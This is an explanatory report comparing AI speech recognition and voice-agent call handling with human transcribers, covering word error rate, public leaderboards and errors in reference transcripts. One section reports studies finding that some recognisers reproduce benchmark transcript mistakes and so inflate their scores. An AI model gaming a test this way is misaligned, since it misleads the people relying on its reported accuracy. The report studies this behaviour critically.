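# How reliable AI speech transcription and automated call handling are compared with human operators

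## How machines and people transcribe speech and handle calls

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley note in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) that hospitals, probation services and police forces now use it on conversations that staff used to write up themselves. A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can act on accounts or databases, so a caller may never reach a person. In the standard design, ASR transcribes the caller's speech before a language model decides what to do, so the agent can act on a wrongly transcribed word.

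*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a 1952 Bell Labs machine that could recognize ten digits spoken by one particular person. It compared each sound with ten stored patterns. Later systems chained three separate models, one for speech sounds, one for pronunciation and one for likely word sequences. Current systems use a single neural network trained on huge collections of transcribed audio.

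### From the phone line to text

A customer who rings a shop and says "please do not cancel my order" speaks for about a second and a half, since an average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second. A telephone system measures the sound wave 8,000 times a second and turns the sentence into about 12,000 numbers. Sampling at that rate cannot capture frequencies above 4,000 Hz, half the sampling rate, and phone networks have usually cut more than that. *Bandwidth Extension of Narrowband Speech for Low Bit-Rate Wideband Coding* (2016) gives the telephone band as 300 to 3,400 Hz, against 50 to 8,000 Hz for the wideband speech of videoconferencing. Narrowband calls still occur. For *mu-bench* (2026), a collection of test recordings for speech recognisers, native speakers rang an AI banking agent from their own phones, and the audio arrived at 8 kHz.

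According to *Extension spectrale d'un signal de parole de la bande téléphonique* (2016), the ear relies on the high frequencies missing from telephone speech to tell the consonants s, f and sh apart. This is why people spell surnames over the phone with phrases like "F for Freddie". Human listeners on the same line miss these frequencies too, so this part of the problem is not unique to machines.

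Phone audio also has a lower sampling rate than the 16,000 samples a second that many recognisers expect. Software can raise the rate but can't restore the frequencies the line removed. *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* (2018) likens the effect to writing zeros into the upper frequency bands. Its remedy was to reduce about half of the training audio to phone quality and compress the recordings in randomly chosen formats, so that the network would be trained on poor sound before it handled real calls.

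The microphone also picks up people talking near the caller. Zolkepli points out in *The Voice on the Line* (2026) that noise suppression doesn't help with this because it keeps speech, so the words of a colleague at the next desk can end up in the caller's transcript.

The recogniser first cuts the sound into overlapping frames. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely copied recogniser and the main example in Jurafsky and Martin, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one. The software measures the energy in 128 frequency bands for each frame. The customer's sentence becomes about 150 frames, and a further layer halves that to 75, which is still many frames for six words.

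The encoder, a neural network, then turns each position into a vector. This list of numbers, which contains no words yet, describes the sound at that position in the context of the sounds before and after it.

Words come from the decoder, which writes the text one token (a word, or a piece of one) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin call it essentially a conditional language model. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the audio X and the tokens already on the page, and the probability of a whole transcript is the product of the steps:

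p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

After "please do", the candidates for the next word include "not" and "now", which begin with the same consonant. If line noise has blurred the end of the word, the audio barely favours either, so the decoder chooses based on what it has learned about English. That should help here, since hardly anyone says "please do now cancel", but it makes errors more likely when a caller says something rare, such as an uncommon surname that sounds like a common one. The decoder also uses any wrong token as evidence when choosing every later token.

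Some recognisers do not depend on their own earlier output. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network labels each frame with a letter or a blank and then merges the repeats. Jurafsky and Martin rate CTC as less accurate than token-by-token recognition but easier to use live, because it can produce text before the speaker has finished.

### A large language model as the decoder

An ordinary decoder learns a language from transcripts paired with audio, which are much harder to find than plain text. The main reason to replace it with a large language model (LLM) is that the LLM has already been trained on a large amount of plain text. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking of speech recognisers, that both kinds of decoder share the same underlying architecture and write token by token. The LLM differs in that it was first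 trained on large text collections and can work alone as a text model. In March 2026, about one in six of the open-source systems on the leaderboard had an LLM decoder. The term "LLM-based transcription" covers these systems and also those, such as Whisper, whose decoder only works like a language model.

An LLM takes in text, so audio has to be converted before the LLM can use it. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) explains the usual arrangement, in which a small network called a projector sits between the speech encoder and the LLM. The projector shortens the sequence of audio vectors, because running an LLM over so many takes a lot of computation, and converts each remaining vector into the format the LLM uses for pieces of text. In many designs, the converted audio and a written prompt then form one input sequence. *Encoder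 Awakening via Adapters* (2026) gives the example of Canary-Qwen, which connects a speech encoder to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Developers often leave the LLM's weights unchanged and train only small added modules.

The practical novelty is the prompt, which lets a company give the recogniser its product names, or a clinic its drug names, before the audio starts. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) compared three LLM-based systems that accept such lists and found that they did better on a word near the beginning of the prompt, so the order of the list matters. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that with older methods, which use a list to steer the decoder directly, the recogniser sometimes inserts a listed word that nobody said. A prompt can probably have the same effect, though the evidence on the older methods doesn't establish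 that.

Using an LLM also slows transcription, because it is a large network that has to run once for every token. *SpecASR* (2025) identifies the LLM as the main bottleneck in this kind of recogniser. The delay hardly matters for a transcript that someone will read the next day, but a caller waiting for an answer will notice it.

### What the transcriber and the call handler do

Careful human transcribers go over the same audio several times. *Linguistic Resources for Meeting Speech Recognition* (Glenn and Strassel, 2006) describes the routine at the Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania centre that supplies speech data to researchers. The transcriber splits the recording at breaths and pauses into stretches of three to eight seconds, listens to each and types every word. One hearing is usually enough. If a stretch needs three or more, the transcriber marks it as uncertain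 and moves on. A second pass checks the text against the audio, returns to the marked places and adds details such as speaker identity and broken-off words. The team leader then makes a final pass. Two decades later, *mu-bench* used a shorter process in which professional native speakers wrote the transcript in one pass and a second, independent pass corrected it.

Glenn and Strassel estimated that a careful transcript of a thirty-minute phone call between two people takes twenty hours or more. Everyday transcription is faster. Harrington and colleagues put it at four to ten times the length of the audio, and an oral historian on Oxford University Press's OUPblog suggests allowing five to ten hours per recorded hour, including checking. Those are rules of thumb, but a measured figure falls in the same range. In Gorisch and Schmidt's *Evaluating Workflows for Creating Orthographic Transcripts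 for Oral Corpora* (2024), two assistants timed themselves with a stopwatch as they transcribed German interviews and dialect recordings, partly by typing from scratch and partly by correcting machine drafts. They spent 64 hours on 9 hours of audio, about seven hours per recorded hour.

A call handler's job differs from a transcriber's, and exact wording is a small part of it. The handler works out what the caller wants, verifies that the caller is entitled to it, makes the change in the company's system and records what happened so that the next colleague to open the account can follow it. The AI agent in the *mu-bench* banking calls had to authenticate callers by name, email address or phone number, check the status of a card, raise a credit limit, dispute a transaction and issue a code for tracking the case. A handler can miss some of the caller's small talk and still do all of this correctly,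 but one who hears every word can still type the wrong amount. A handler can also read a number back and ask the caller to confirm it, whereas someone transcribing a recording can only play it again.

### Counting errors

To score a transcript, an evaluator needs a reference transcript, the human-made version that counts as correct. Software lines the two up word by word, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and sorts the differences. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a spoken word missing from the transcript, and an insertion is an extra word that the reference lacks. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is

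WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the recogniser turns the customer's sentence into "please do now cancel my order". That is one substitution in six words, or 16.7%, and the shop now has a written instruction to do the opposite of what the customer asked. Other slips in the same sentence compare with it as follows:

| Transcript of "please do not cancel my order" | Errors | WER | Request preserved? |
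|---|---|---|---|
| please do now cancel my order | 1 substitution | 16.7% | No, reversed |
| please do not cancel order | 1 deletion | 16.7% | Yes |
| please do not cancel my new order | 1 insertion | 16.7% | Mostly |
| please don't cancel my order | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 33.3% | Yes |

WER gives every word the same weight. If the texts aren't standardised before they are compared, the harmless "don't" raises the error rate twice as much as the disastrous "now". Harrington and colleagues give the example of "I was at home", where a transcript that reads "I was not at home" and one that only drops "at" both have a WER of 25%. In a 1,000-word consultation, a wrong digit in a dose adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate if the digit is a separate word, while twenty missing instances of "the" add two points.

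Jurafsky and Martin write that researchers generally agree a measure that weights errors differently would be better, but that nobody has found one to suit every use. Some scores compare the meaning of two sentences by turning each into a vector, but Harrington and colleagues find these scores hard to interpret. How much an error matters also depends on the setting. Transcribing "gum" as "gun" matters little in a podcast but a lot in a police interview.

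WER can exceed 100%, because it is divided by the number of words in the reference and a recogniser can add any number of extra words. If a caller says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", two insertions over one spoken word give a WER of 200%. A single misheard word can also count as several errors if the system transcribes it as more than one word. Harrington and colleagues found "summer's" transcribed as "some of us", which the standard formula treats as a substitution and two insertions. They sensibly counted it as one error, because the system had misheard only one word.

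Before calculating WER, evaluators normalise both texts to remove differences of format. If the reference has "I ordered twenty five" and the machine wrote "I ordered 25", the mismatch counts as a substitution and a deletion in four words, which gives a correct transcript a WER of 50%. A normaliser writes both numbers in the same form, and the WER drops to zero. The usual rules also lower-case everything, expand "don't" to "do not" and delete "um" and "uh". These rules are needed because human transcribers follow different house styles. The transcripts in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a set of role-played service calls, keep every "um" and spell out "five dollars", and a recogniser that prints "$5" shouldn't lose points for it. Real errors, such as "now" for "not", still count after normalisation.

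Rules that ignore harmless differences between transcripts can go too far and erase differences in meaning. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that tests AI models, treats "(303) 775-4498" and "303 775 4498" as the same phone number but preserves leading zeros and symbols that carry meaning, as in "$50". It also keeps "twelve million twelve million" as two numbers rather than adding them up to twenty-four million. Artificial Analysis changed its rules in February, April and May 2026, each time to stop counting more harmless variants as errors. A recogniser's score could therefore have improved over those months with no change in its transcripts, and error rates from two evaluators with different rules are not strictly comparable.

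## Word error rates of current systems and of human transcribers

Most current error rates for English come from two public rankings, Artificial Analysis's AA-WER and the Open ASR Leaderboard. In November 2026, the best system on AA-WER got about one word in sixty wrong, and the best on the Open ASR Leaderboard got about one in twenty-three wrong. Neither average includes recordings of real customer calls, and both are calculated against transcripts written by people, which also contain mistakes.

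### Scores on the two rankings

When Artificial Analysis released *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) in February, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest word error rate, at 2.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. By late November, six models had overtaken Scribe v2 on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview was first at 1.7% and Scribe v3 was second at 1.9%, with Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 and a China Telecom model both at 2.0%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a rate of 2.6% and OpenAI's GPT Transcribe 3.3%.

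Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2 on 3 September. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) puts the model second on AA-WER, so that ranking doesn't support the headline's claim about accuracy. The model ranks first on FLEURS, a multilingual test in which people read out sentences from Wikipedia, with an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages.

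AA-WER combines about eight hours of audio from three sources. The last column below gives Scribe v2's results in February.

| Part of AA-WER | Audio | Length | Weight | Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Scripted requests, mostly of the kind people make to voice agents, read aloud | 250 minutes, 469 clips | 50% | 1.6% |
| VoxPopuli-Cleaned-AA | Speeches in the European Parliament | 119 minutes, 628 clips | 25% | 1.8% |
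| Earnings22-Cleaned-AA | Companies' earnings calls with investors | 115 minutes, 6 recordings | 25% | 4.1% |

The overall score is the weighted sum, 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 4.1, or 2.3%. Earnings calls account for about 1 of those 2.3 percentage points, so nearly half of February's leading score came from six recordings.

The largest part, AA-AgentTalk, resembles a customer's call more in vocabulary than in delivery. Participants from 17 accent groups read prompts into their own laptops and phones, about 70% of them in quiet rooms. A quarter of the recordings have an assigned style, such as fast, quiet or tired speech. In one sample, a customer starts an account number with "A A C" and corrects it to "A C C". But the participants read from a script, nobody interrupted them, and the sound never passed through a telephone network. The set's main advantage is that Artificial Analysis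 keeps it private, so developers can't train on it.

Small gaps between the leading models mean little. In November the ranking listed OpenAI's older Whisper Large v3 at 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1%, depending on which company hosted it. Between February and November, Scribe v2 went from 2.3% to 2.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.1% to 2.9%, most likely because Artificial Analysis twice relaxed its normalisation rules. The first-placed model leads the second by 0.2 points, no more than the change in Gemini's score.

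The Open ASR Leaderboard uses far more audio. In March 2026 its main English test had about 170 hours in eight sets, which Srivastav and colleagues cut into pieces of at most 30 seconds, with a few exceptions. Financial meetings made up 100 of those hours and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos another 40. The rest was workplace meetings, earnings calls, parliamentary speeches, TED talks and two more sets of audiobooks. Each set had the same weight in the average, so three hours of TED talks counted for as much as the 100 hours of financial meetings. Of the 86 systems on the leaderboard, Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate, 5.42%, followed by Zoom's Scribe v1 with 5.47%.

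Longer recordings are ranked separately, and their error rates are higher. Scribe v2 had the lowest rate in March, at 7.32%, and the best open model had 9.73%. Half of the test's 320 hours are sociolinguistic interviews from CORAAL, a collection of African American speech, and most of the rest are earnings calls.

By November, according to Harrington and colleagues, the lowest error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard was about 4.4%, with rates of around 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. Better recognisers account for only part of the fall from 5.42%, because the test has changed too. According to the documentation for OpenMOSS's *MOSS Transcribe preview 2B*, an open recogniser that averages 4.87%, the leaderboard no longer includes the TED talks. The 5.04% average for Audio8's *ARK ASR 3B* also excludes them. The leaderboard has probably also begun to use corrected transcripts.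 In August 2026, Boson AI ran the leaderboard's software on *Orze-ASR-3Way*, which combines the outputs of three recognisers, with corrected transcripts for four of the seven remaining test sets.

The two rankings differ on which systems are best. On the Open ASR Leaderboard's short clips in March, Cohere's model had a word error rate of 5.42%, compared with 5.83% for Scribe v2. On AA-WER, the error rate is 4.6% for Cohere's model and 2.2% for Scribe v2. Recording length explains some of the difference, since Scribe v2 was also well ahead on the Open ASR Leaderboard's long recordings. The human transcripts that the public tests use as references are probably another reason.

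### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

A recogniser's correct word counts as an error if the reference transcript has the wrong one. One VoxPopuli reference has "third counties" where the speaker in the European Parliament said "third countries". Another leaves out the opening "Thank you" from "Thank you Mr President". Artificial Analysis checked the references for its VoxPopuli and Earnings22 clips by hand, corrected such mistakes, and scored the same recognisers again.

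With corrected transcripts, the models' average WER fell by 3.5 percentage points on the parliamentary speeches and by 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Whisper Large v3's WER fell by 5.1 and 6.4 points. Google's Chirp 2 was the only model that did worse on the speeches after the correction, and none did worse on the calls. The company had also been using AMI, a set of recorded workplace meetings, but dropped it because correcting its transcripts would have required too many judgement calls.

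Corrections this large exceed the entire error rate of a current leading system. Scribe v2's 1.8% on the corrected speeches therefore can't be compared with another system's 5.5% on the uncorrected ones, even though both are "VoxPopuli" scores.

Errors in reference transcripts also reward recognisers that repeat them. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found 1,113 places in VoxPopuli where four independent recognisers all contradicted the reference in the same way. These suspected mistakes affected 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In the part of the data that people had corrected, 93% of the suspected mistakes were among the corrections. A perfect transcript would thus have a word error rate of about 3% on this test, and a recogniser can only score lower by repeating some of the mistakes.

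Several speech recognisers repeat mistakes in the VoxPopuli reference transcripts. Of the 11 open models in Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, the six with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced between 18% and 30% of the mistakes. Models with error rates of 6.5% or higher reproduced at most 10%. In one example, a speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred" amendments, but the reference has "more than 1 amendments", and so do the transcripts from Cohere's and Microsoft's models.

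A little arithmetic shows how much this can distort a ranking. Let r be the share of reference words that are wrong and f the share of those mistakes that a recogniser reproduces. The test wrongly penalises it on r(1 − f) of the words and misses its real errors on rf of them. If the recogniser is right wherever it doesn't reproduce the mistake, then

true WER ≈ measured WER − r(1 − 2f)

If the reference transcript has an error rate (r) of 3%, a recogniser that scores 5.5% against it and reproduces a quarter of its mistakes has a true error rate of about 4.0%. A recogniser that scores 6.5% and reproduces a twentieth of the mistakes has a true error rate of about 3.8%, so it is more accurate despite its worse public score.

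A recogniser can reproduce an omission even when the words are audible, and Lebryk and colleagues found that the models pick up on the sound of the benchmark. All 11 models transcribed the phrase "Thank you, Mr President" when a synthetic voice unconnected with the Parliament read the sentence containing it. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a real VoxPopuli clip also made several models transcribe what the speaker had said. In another test, the researchers silenced numbers in audiobook recordings, and some of the top models still printed the exact missing number 30% to 40% of the time. Guessing from the sentence can't fully explain this, because several models did it less often on new recordings from the same sources.

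The researchers don't know how the models acquired this behaviour. Having the test's speakers in the training data isn't enough to explain it, because the models reproduced mistakes just as often for speakers who weren't in the data. The evidence suggests that public scores overstate the models' accuracy on other audio. It also suggests that the models haven't become worse at transcribing other audio, since they mostly transcribe faithfully when the audio no longer sounds like the benchmark.

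Cohere's model is one of the six that reproduce the most mistakes. This may partly explain why it ranks so much lower on AA-WER, which gives half its weight to private recordings and uses corrected references for the rest. Lebryk and colleagues tested only open models, so it is unknown how often Scribe v2 reproduces such mistakes.

Private test data is the obvious remedy. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of private recordings, two thirds of them conversation, that the leaderboard's operators added in May. The recordings came from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI, and the operators left them out of the default average. Both companies also sell training data to developers of recognisers, so a developer who had bought similar recordings could have an advantage without having seen the test.

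### From read sentences to customer calls

Speech is easier or harder to transcribe depending largely on whether the speaker is reading, giving a prepared talk or conversing. The next table compares error rates on the leaderboard's seven remaining sets. Boson AI used corrected reference transcripts where they existed (marked with an asterisk), but OpenMOSS does not say that the references it used to score its recogniser were corrected.

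| Test set | Speech | OpenMOSS's recogniser | Boson AI's combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 1.21% | 1.02% |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 2.84% | 2.41% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 1.63% | 1.58% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 5.39% | 2.78%* |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 6.78% | 6.68%* |
| Earnings22 | Earnings calls | 7.84% | 5.24%* |
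| AMI | Workplace meetings | 8.37% | 6.93%* |

The systems have nearly the same error rate on audiobooks, so the large difference between them on parliamentary speeches probably comes mainly from corrections to the reference transcripts. With fewer errors in the references, error rates still rise as expected, from about 1% for clear reading to 3% for prepared speeches and 7% for people talking in a meeting. Boson AI tuned its combination on these same test sets, so the figures overstate its accuracy, but the differences between kinds of speech are much larger than any likely gain from tuning.

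The two corporate sets fit the pattern less well. Financial meetings and earnings calls are similar events, but the error rate on one is at most a third of the rate on the other. Accents, sound quality and how carefully the reference transcripts were prepared can all matter as much as whether someone is speaking from a script.

For customer service, the best recent evidence is *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, which contains 128.6 hours of role-played calls in 14 English accents. Pairs of speakers agreed on a topic such as banking or travel and then improvised, so the recordings include the false starts and repetitions that read prompts lack. None of the material was public before April 2026. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, had the lowest average WER, 7.4%, under the same basic scoring rules as the Open ASR Leaderboard. Extra scoring rules for this data lowered every model's WER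 by about one percentage point.

Even the best model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had more than twice the error rate on some accents as on others. With one common way of dividing up the audio, its error rate was 4.7% for Australian speakers and 5.0% for speakers of General American, but 10.9% for Singaporean and 11.1% for Scottish speakers. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so one person who is hard to understand can shift an accent's figure.

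How the software cuts up a call also affects accuracy, because most of these recognisers need short pieces of audio. Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 10.7% when people marked the start and end of each stretch of speech. The rate rose to 15.0% with a voice activity detector, a small model that detects speech, and to 42.9% when the audio was cut every 30 seconds regardless of where speech fell. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate hardly changed, and was lowest on whole minutes of audio. A buyer cannot predict these differences from a leaderboard score alone.

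Small samples of calls can mislead too. Boson AI ran one recogniser on three sets of 200 segments from the AppTek recordings, each set drawn from different calls, and got error rates of 10.2%, 7.2% and 9.5%. A company that tests a system on a few dozen of its own calls could easily get a result two or three percentage points away from the system's long-run average.

AppTek's speakers used an internet calling platform that recorded at 16 kHz, twice the sampling rate of an ordinary phone line, and 78% of the recordings were made in quiet homes. The error rate would therefore probably be higher than 7.4% for a customer calling from a car on an ordinary phone line.

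*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center recorded 785 online streams of American religious radio in July 2025 and transcribed about 172,000 hours of them with large-v3-turbo, a slimmed-down version of Whisper. The recordings include a small amount of real telephone speech from phone-ins. To check the transcripts, people transcribed a sample of 600 clips averaging just under a minute each. The recogniser's WER was 5.14% on the 599 clips that contained transcribable speech.

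The error rate was 3.87% on sermons and services, 5.23% on interviews and 7.55% on segments with callers. The figure for segments with callers comes from only 42 clips, about 40 minutes of audio, and has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3% to 10.2%. Those segments presumably also include the host, who speaks into a studio microphone, so the rate for the callers alone may well be higher. Errors were also more common in clips that a simple automatic check had flagged for problems such as noise, distortion or long silences, at 7.30% against 4.65% for the rest.

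WER also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, points out that a WER of 9% on eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing entirely.

### How often people get it wrong

Developers have long compared speech recognisers with human transcribers, and some reported almost a decade ago that the two were equally accurate. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) describes the best-known case, a 2016–2017 study by Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft. They used recorded telephone conversations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had chosen as a test in 2000. One professional transcribed each conversation and a second checked the text. On one part of the test, the professionals had a word error rate of 5.9% and Microsoft's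 recogniser 5.8%. On the other part, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

Saon and colleagues at IBM disputed the human figure in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They had people transcribe the same two parts again, with error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM's own recogniser had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. On the harder part, machines were either level with people or more than three points behind, depending on which team of transcribers was the standard, and the choice of team affected the result far more than the choice of recogniser.

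Conversations, unlike read speech, have no script to check a transcript against, so Microsoft had to score its professional transcribers against transcripts that other people had made earlier. McGuire calls this somewhat circular, though unavoidable. If a professional and the earlier transcriber heard a mumbled word differently, the difference counted as the professional's error.

The religious radio study has a more recent human baseline. A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, about an hour and a half of audio. The word error rate between the two human versions was 2.57%, compared with 5.14% for the recogniser. Bestvater and colleagues call this gap modest and conclude that automatic transcription is approaching human agreement.

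That is too generous to the machine. The 2.57% contains the mistakes of two people, while the 5.14% contains those of one person and one machine. Suppose that the mistakes rarely fall on the same words and that each person gets a share h of them wrong. Then

h + h = 2.57%, so h ≈ 1.3%

m + h = 5.14%, so m ≈ 3.9%

Under these assumptions, the recogniser makes three times as many errors as a person, whereas comparing the published figures directly suggests twice as many.

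Other features of the study may make the machine look worse than it is. The researchers standardised capitals, punctuation, spacing and numbers before scoring, but they don't mention removing "um" or expanding contractions. McGuire notes that recognisers are often designed to leave out hesitations, and each one that a human transcriber had typed would then count as a deletion. Two people working from the same instructions don't have this problem. The recogniser, Whisper Large v3 Turbo, also trails the best of 2026, with an error rate of 4.6% at best on Artificial Analysis' ranking, against 1.7% for the leader.

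The figure for human transcribers also comes from only a sixth of the clips, and Bestvater and colleagues don't give the recogniser's score on those 100 alone. If those clips contained more sermons and fewer callers than the full sample, the transcribers had an easier job than the recogniser. The study supports the conclusion that people were more accurate than this recogniser on this kind of radio, but it doesn't establish a precise ratio between their error rates.

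### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Disagreement between human transcribers limits what a low WER can show. If 1.3% of the words in a reference transcript are wrong, as the radio estimate implies for one person's transcript, a recogniser that made no mistakes would score 1.3%. One that scored 1.7% might have a true error rate of 0.4% if it avoided all of the reference's mistakes, or 3.0% if it repeated them all, since the repeated mistakes would not be counted. When scores are this close to the reference's error rate, a lower score does not prove that a transcript is better.

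Artificial Analysis has tried to lower this limit by having staff review every reference transcript. It still describes its corrected VoxPopuli and Earnings22 transcripts as a best effort and invites users to report problems. It hasn't published how often two of its reviewers disagree, so outsiders can't tell how much of the leading system's 1.7% word error rate comes from the recogniser's mistakes.

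Careful procedures reduce human errors but don't eliminate them. The transcripts in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* came from 85 professional annotators, all native speakers or people who knew the accent well, and experienced colleagues reviewed their work over several rounds. The team then used a speech recogniser to find places where the audio seemed to differ from the text by four words or more. It sent the most suspicious 10% of segments back to people, without showing them the machine's version, and about 40% of those needed minor corrections. At least about 4% of all segments therefore still had a mistake after professional review. The team didn't measure how often its annotators disagreed.

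Comparing two people's transcripts can reveal a possible error where they disagree, but not a mistake they both make. If a caller's name is Smyth and both transcribers type "Smith", they agree but the reference is wrong. A recogniser that outputs "Smith" is then scored as correct, while one that gets "Smyth" from a customer list is scored as wrong. Leaving aside harmless differences such as two acceptable spellings, the transcribers' combined error rate is at least as high as their disagreement rate, and could be much higher.

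Transcribers are especially likely to make the same mistake when they lack the same knowledge. A nickname or a half-finished reference to last week's order may be clear to both speakers, who share background knowledge, but obscure to every transcriber. Dialect can also lead a whole group of listeners to make the same mistake.

The best-known evidence comes from *Testifying while Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters on recordings of everyday sentences in African American English. Court reporters' certification requires at least 95% accuracy, and their transcripts become the official record. On average, the reporters made mistakes in about two of every five sentences. Some of the mistakes changed who had done what, and the reporters often couldn't paraphrase the sentences correctly when asked.

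The reporters transcribed isolated sentences without the context of a hearing, and they couldn't ask anyone to repeat an answer, so their error rate in a real courtroom might be lower. Still, a trained person is not a safe standard for every speaker. If such reporters had written the reference transcripts for a speech recognition test, a recogniser that transcribed African American speakers correctly would have scored badly.

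In the AppTek recordings, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B also made more errors on African American English, with a word error rate of 7.2%, compared with 5.0% for General American. AppTek's annotators were familiar with the accents, so the difference probably comes more from the recogniser's mistakes than from errors in the reference transcripts. These figures can't be compared with the Philadelphia court reporters' results, which count sentences with any mistake rather than wrong words. A ten-word sentence with one wrong word has a 10% word error rate, but the whole sentence counts as wrong in the Philadelphia figure.

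### People and machines on the same recordings

On clearly read speech, machines make fewer errors than at least some people. McGuire reports a 2015 study by Amodei and colleagues that gave audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech to crowdsourced transcribers. Measured against the text of the books, the transcribers' word error rate was 5.83%, compared with 5.33% for the researchers' recogniser, Deep Speech 2. OpenMOSS's recogniser now scores 1.21% on the clean part of the same collection, roughly a fifth of the crowd's rate. But crowd workers aren't careful professionals, and the books have been public for so long that modern language models may have been trained on them. Lebryk and colleagues' test with silenced numbers also suggests that audiobook scores reflect more than the ability to recognise speech. The machines' lead on this material is probably real, but smaller than the figures imply.

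For prepared speech the evidence is mixed. People did better than the recogniser in the radio study, but the recordings mixed sermons, advertisements, discussion and news, and other recognisers have since overtaken the one tested. In February 2026 the best systems had word error rates of 1.7% to 1.8% on corrected parliamentary speeches, which is in the range expected of a good human transcriber if the radio estimate carries over. A second human transcript of those speeches would show whether the systems are better or worse than people.

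Two 2017 comparisons used the same recordings of telephone conversations between people, but in one the recogniser matched the human transcribers and in the other the humans were clearly more accurate. Both results are poor guides to the performance of today's recognisers, which are much better. They still show that any new claim of parity should come with details of how many times the transcribers listened, whether anyone checked their work, and what instructions they had about hesitations and half-words.

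A comparison would be most useful for customer calls, but the AppTek recordings have only one human transcript for each call. A system with a WER of 7.4% on them might be much less accurate than a careful transcriber or about as accurate as a hurried one. To find out, a second team would have to transcribe the same calls, and a third person with time to replay the audio would have to resolve each difference without knowing which version came from the machine. That would still compare the machine with people who can replay the audio, while a call handler hears the customer once, usually while typing. None of these studies measured how many words a handler gets wrong.

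## Misheard, missing and misspelled words in machine transcripts

In everyday conversation, a recogniser's most common mistake is to write a word that sounds like the right one. Harrington and colleagues examined every error in CrisperWhisper's transcripts of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, two English cities with distinctive regional accents. CrisperWhisper is a version of Whisper adapted to write down hesitations as well as words. Each man chatted with another participant about subjects such as hobbies and home towns, and the researchers kept about five minutes of his speech. Conditions were good, with a quiet room, a microphone around each man's neck, and no other voices in the extracts.

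### Wrong words that look right

The transcripts contained 1,341 errors, about 10% of the text. Substitutions made up 59% of them, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. Most of the insertions corrected grammar, as when "for long time" became "for a long time", but one changed "York" to "New York".

Substitutions did more damage. The researchers judged each one in context and found that 88.5% changed the meaning. Not all of those changes matter. For example, the importance of writing "I don't know that" instead of "I didn't know that" depends on the conversation. About half of the substitutions produced nonsense, such as "You sport less time" for "You support Leicester", so the reader can at least tell that something is wrong.

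The most dangerous substitutions were the 26.5% that changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded much like what the speaker said. Someone who reads the transcript without the recording has no reason to doubt them. For example, "When's he coming?" became "When did you come in?", and "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Nine of the 13 men had roughly 50 to 80 errors each. If the overall proportions apply to them, a typical five-minute transcript has about ten of these dangerous substitutions.

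The recogniser got pronouns wrong more often than any other words. Speakers tend to shorten them to a single weak vowel, which leaves little sound to identify them by. In 17 places a swapped pronoun was the only mistake in the passage, as in "both of you" for "both of us". Such a mistake is minor in a chat about hobbies but serious in a record of who agreed to pay.

The recogniser mostly dropped short grammatical words, and about 30% of the deletions fell where the speaker hesitated or restarted a sentence. Many deletions did no harm, but the recogniser also skipped an eleven-second stretch of about 50 words and cut "haven't had the thrill of putting lights on" down to "haven't had the".

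The recogniser's transcript also didn't show which words were guesses. The researchers couldn't make out 69 passages even after repeated listening. The recogniser wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Nobody could check the 57, so some may be correct. Careful human transcribers mark such passages as uncertain so that readers know where to be cautious.

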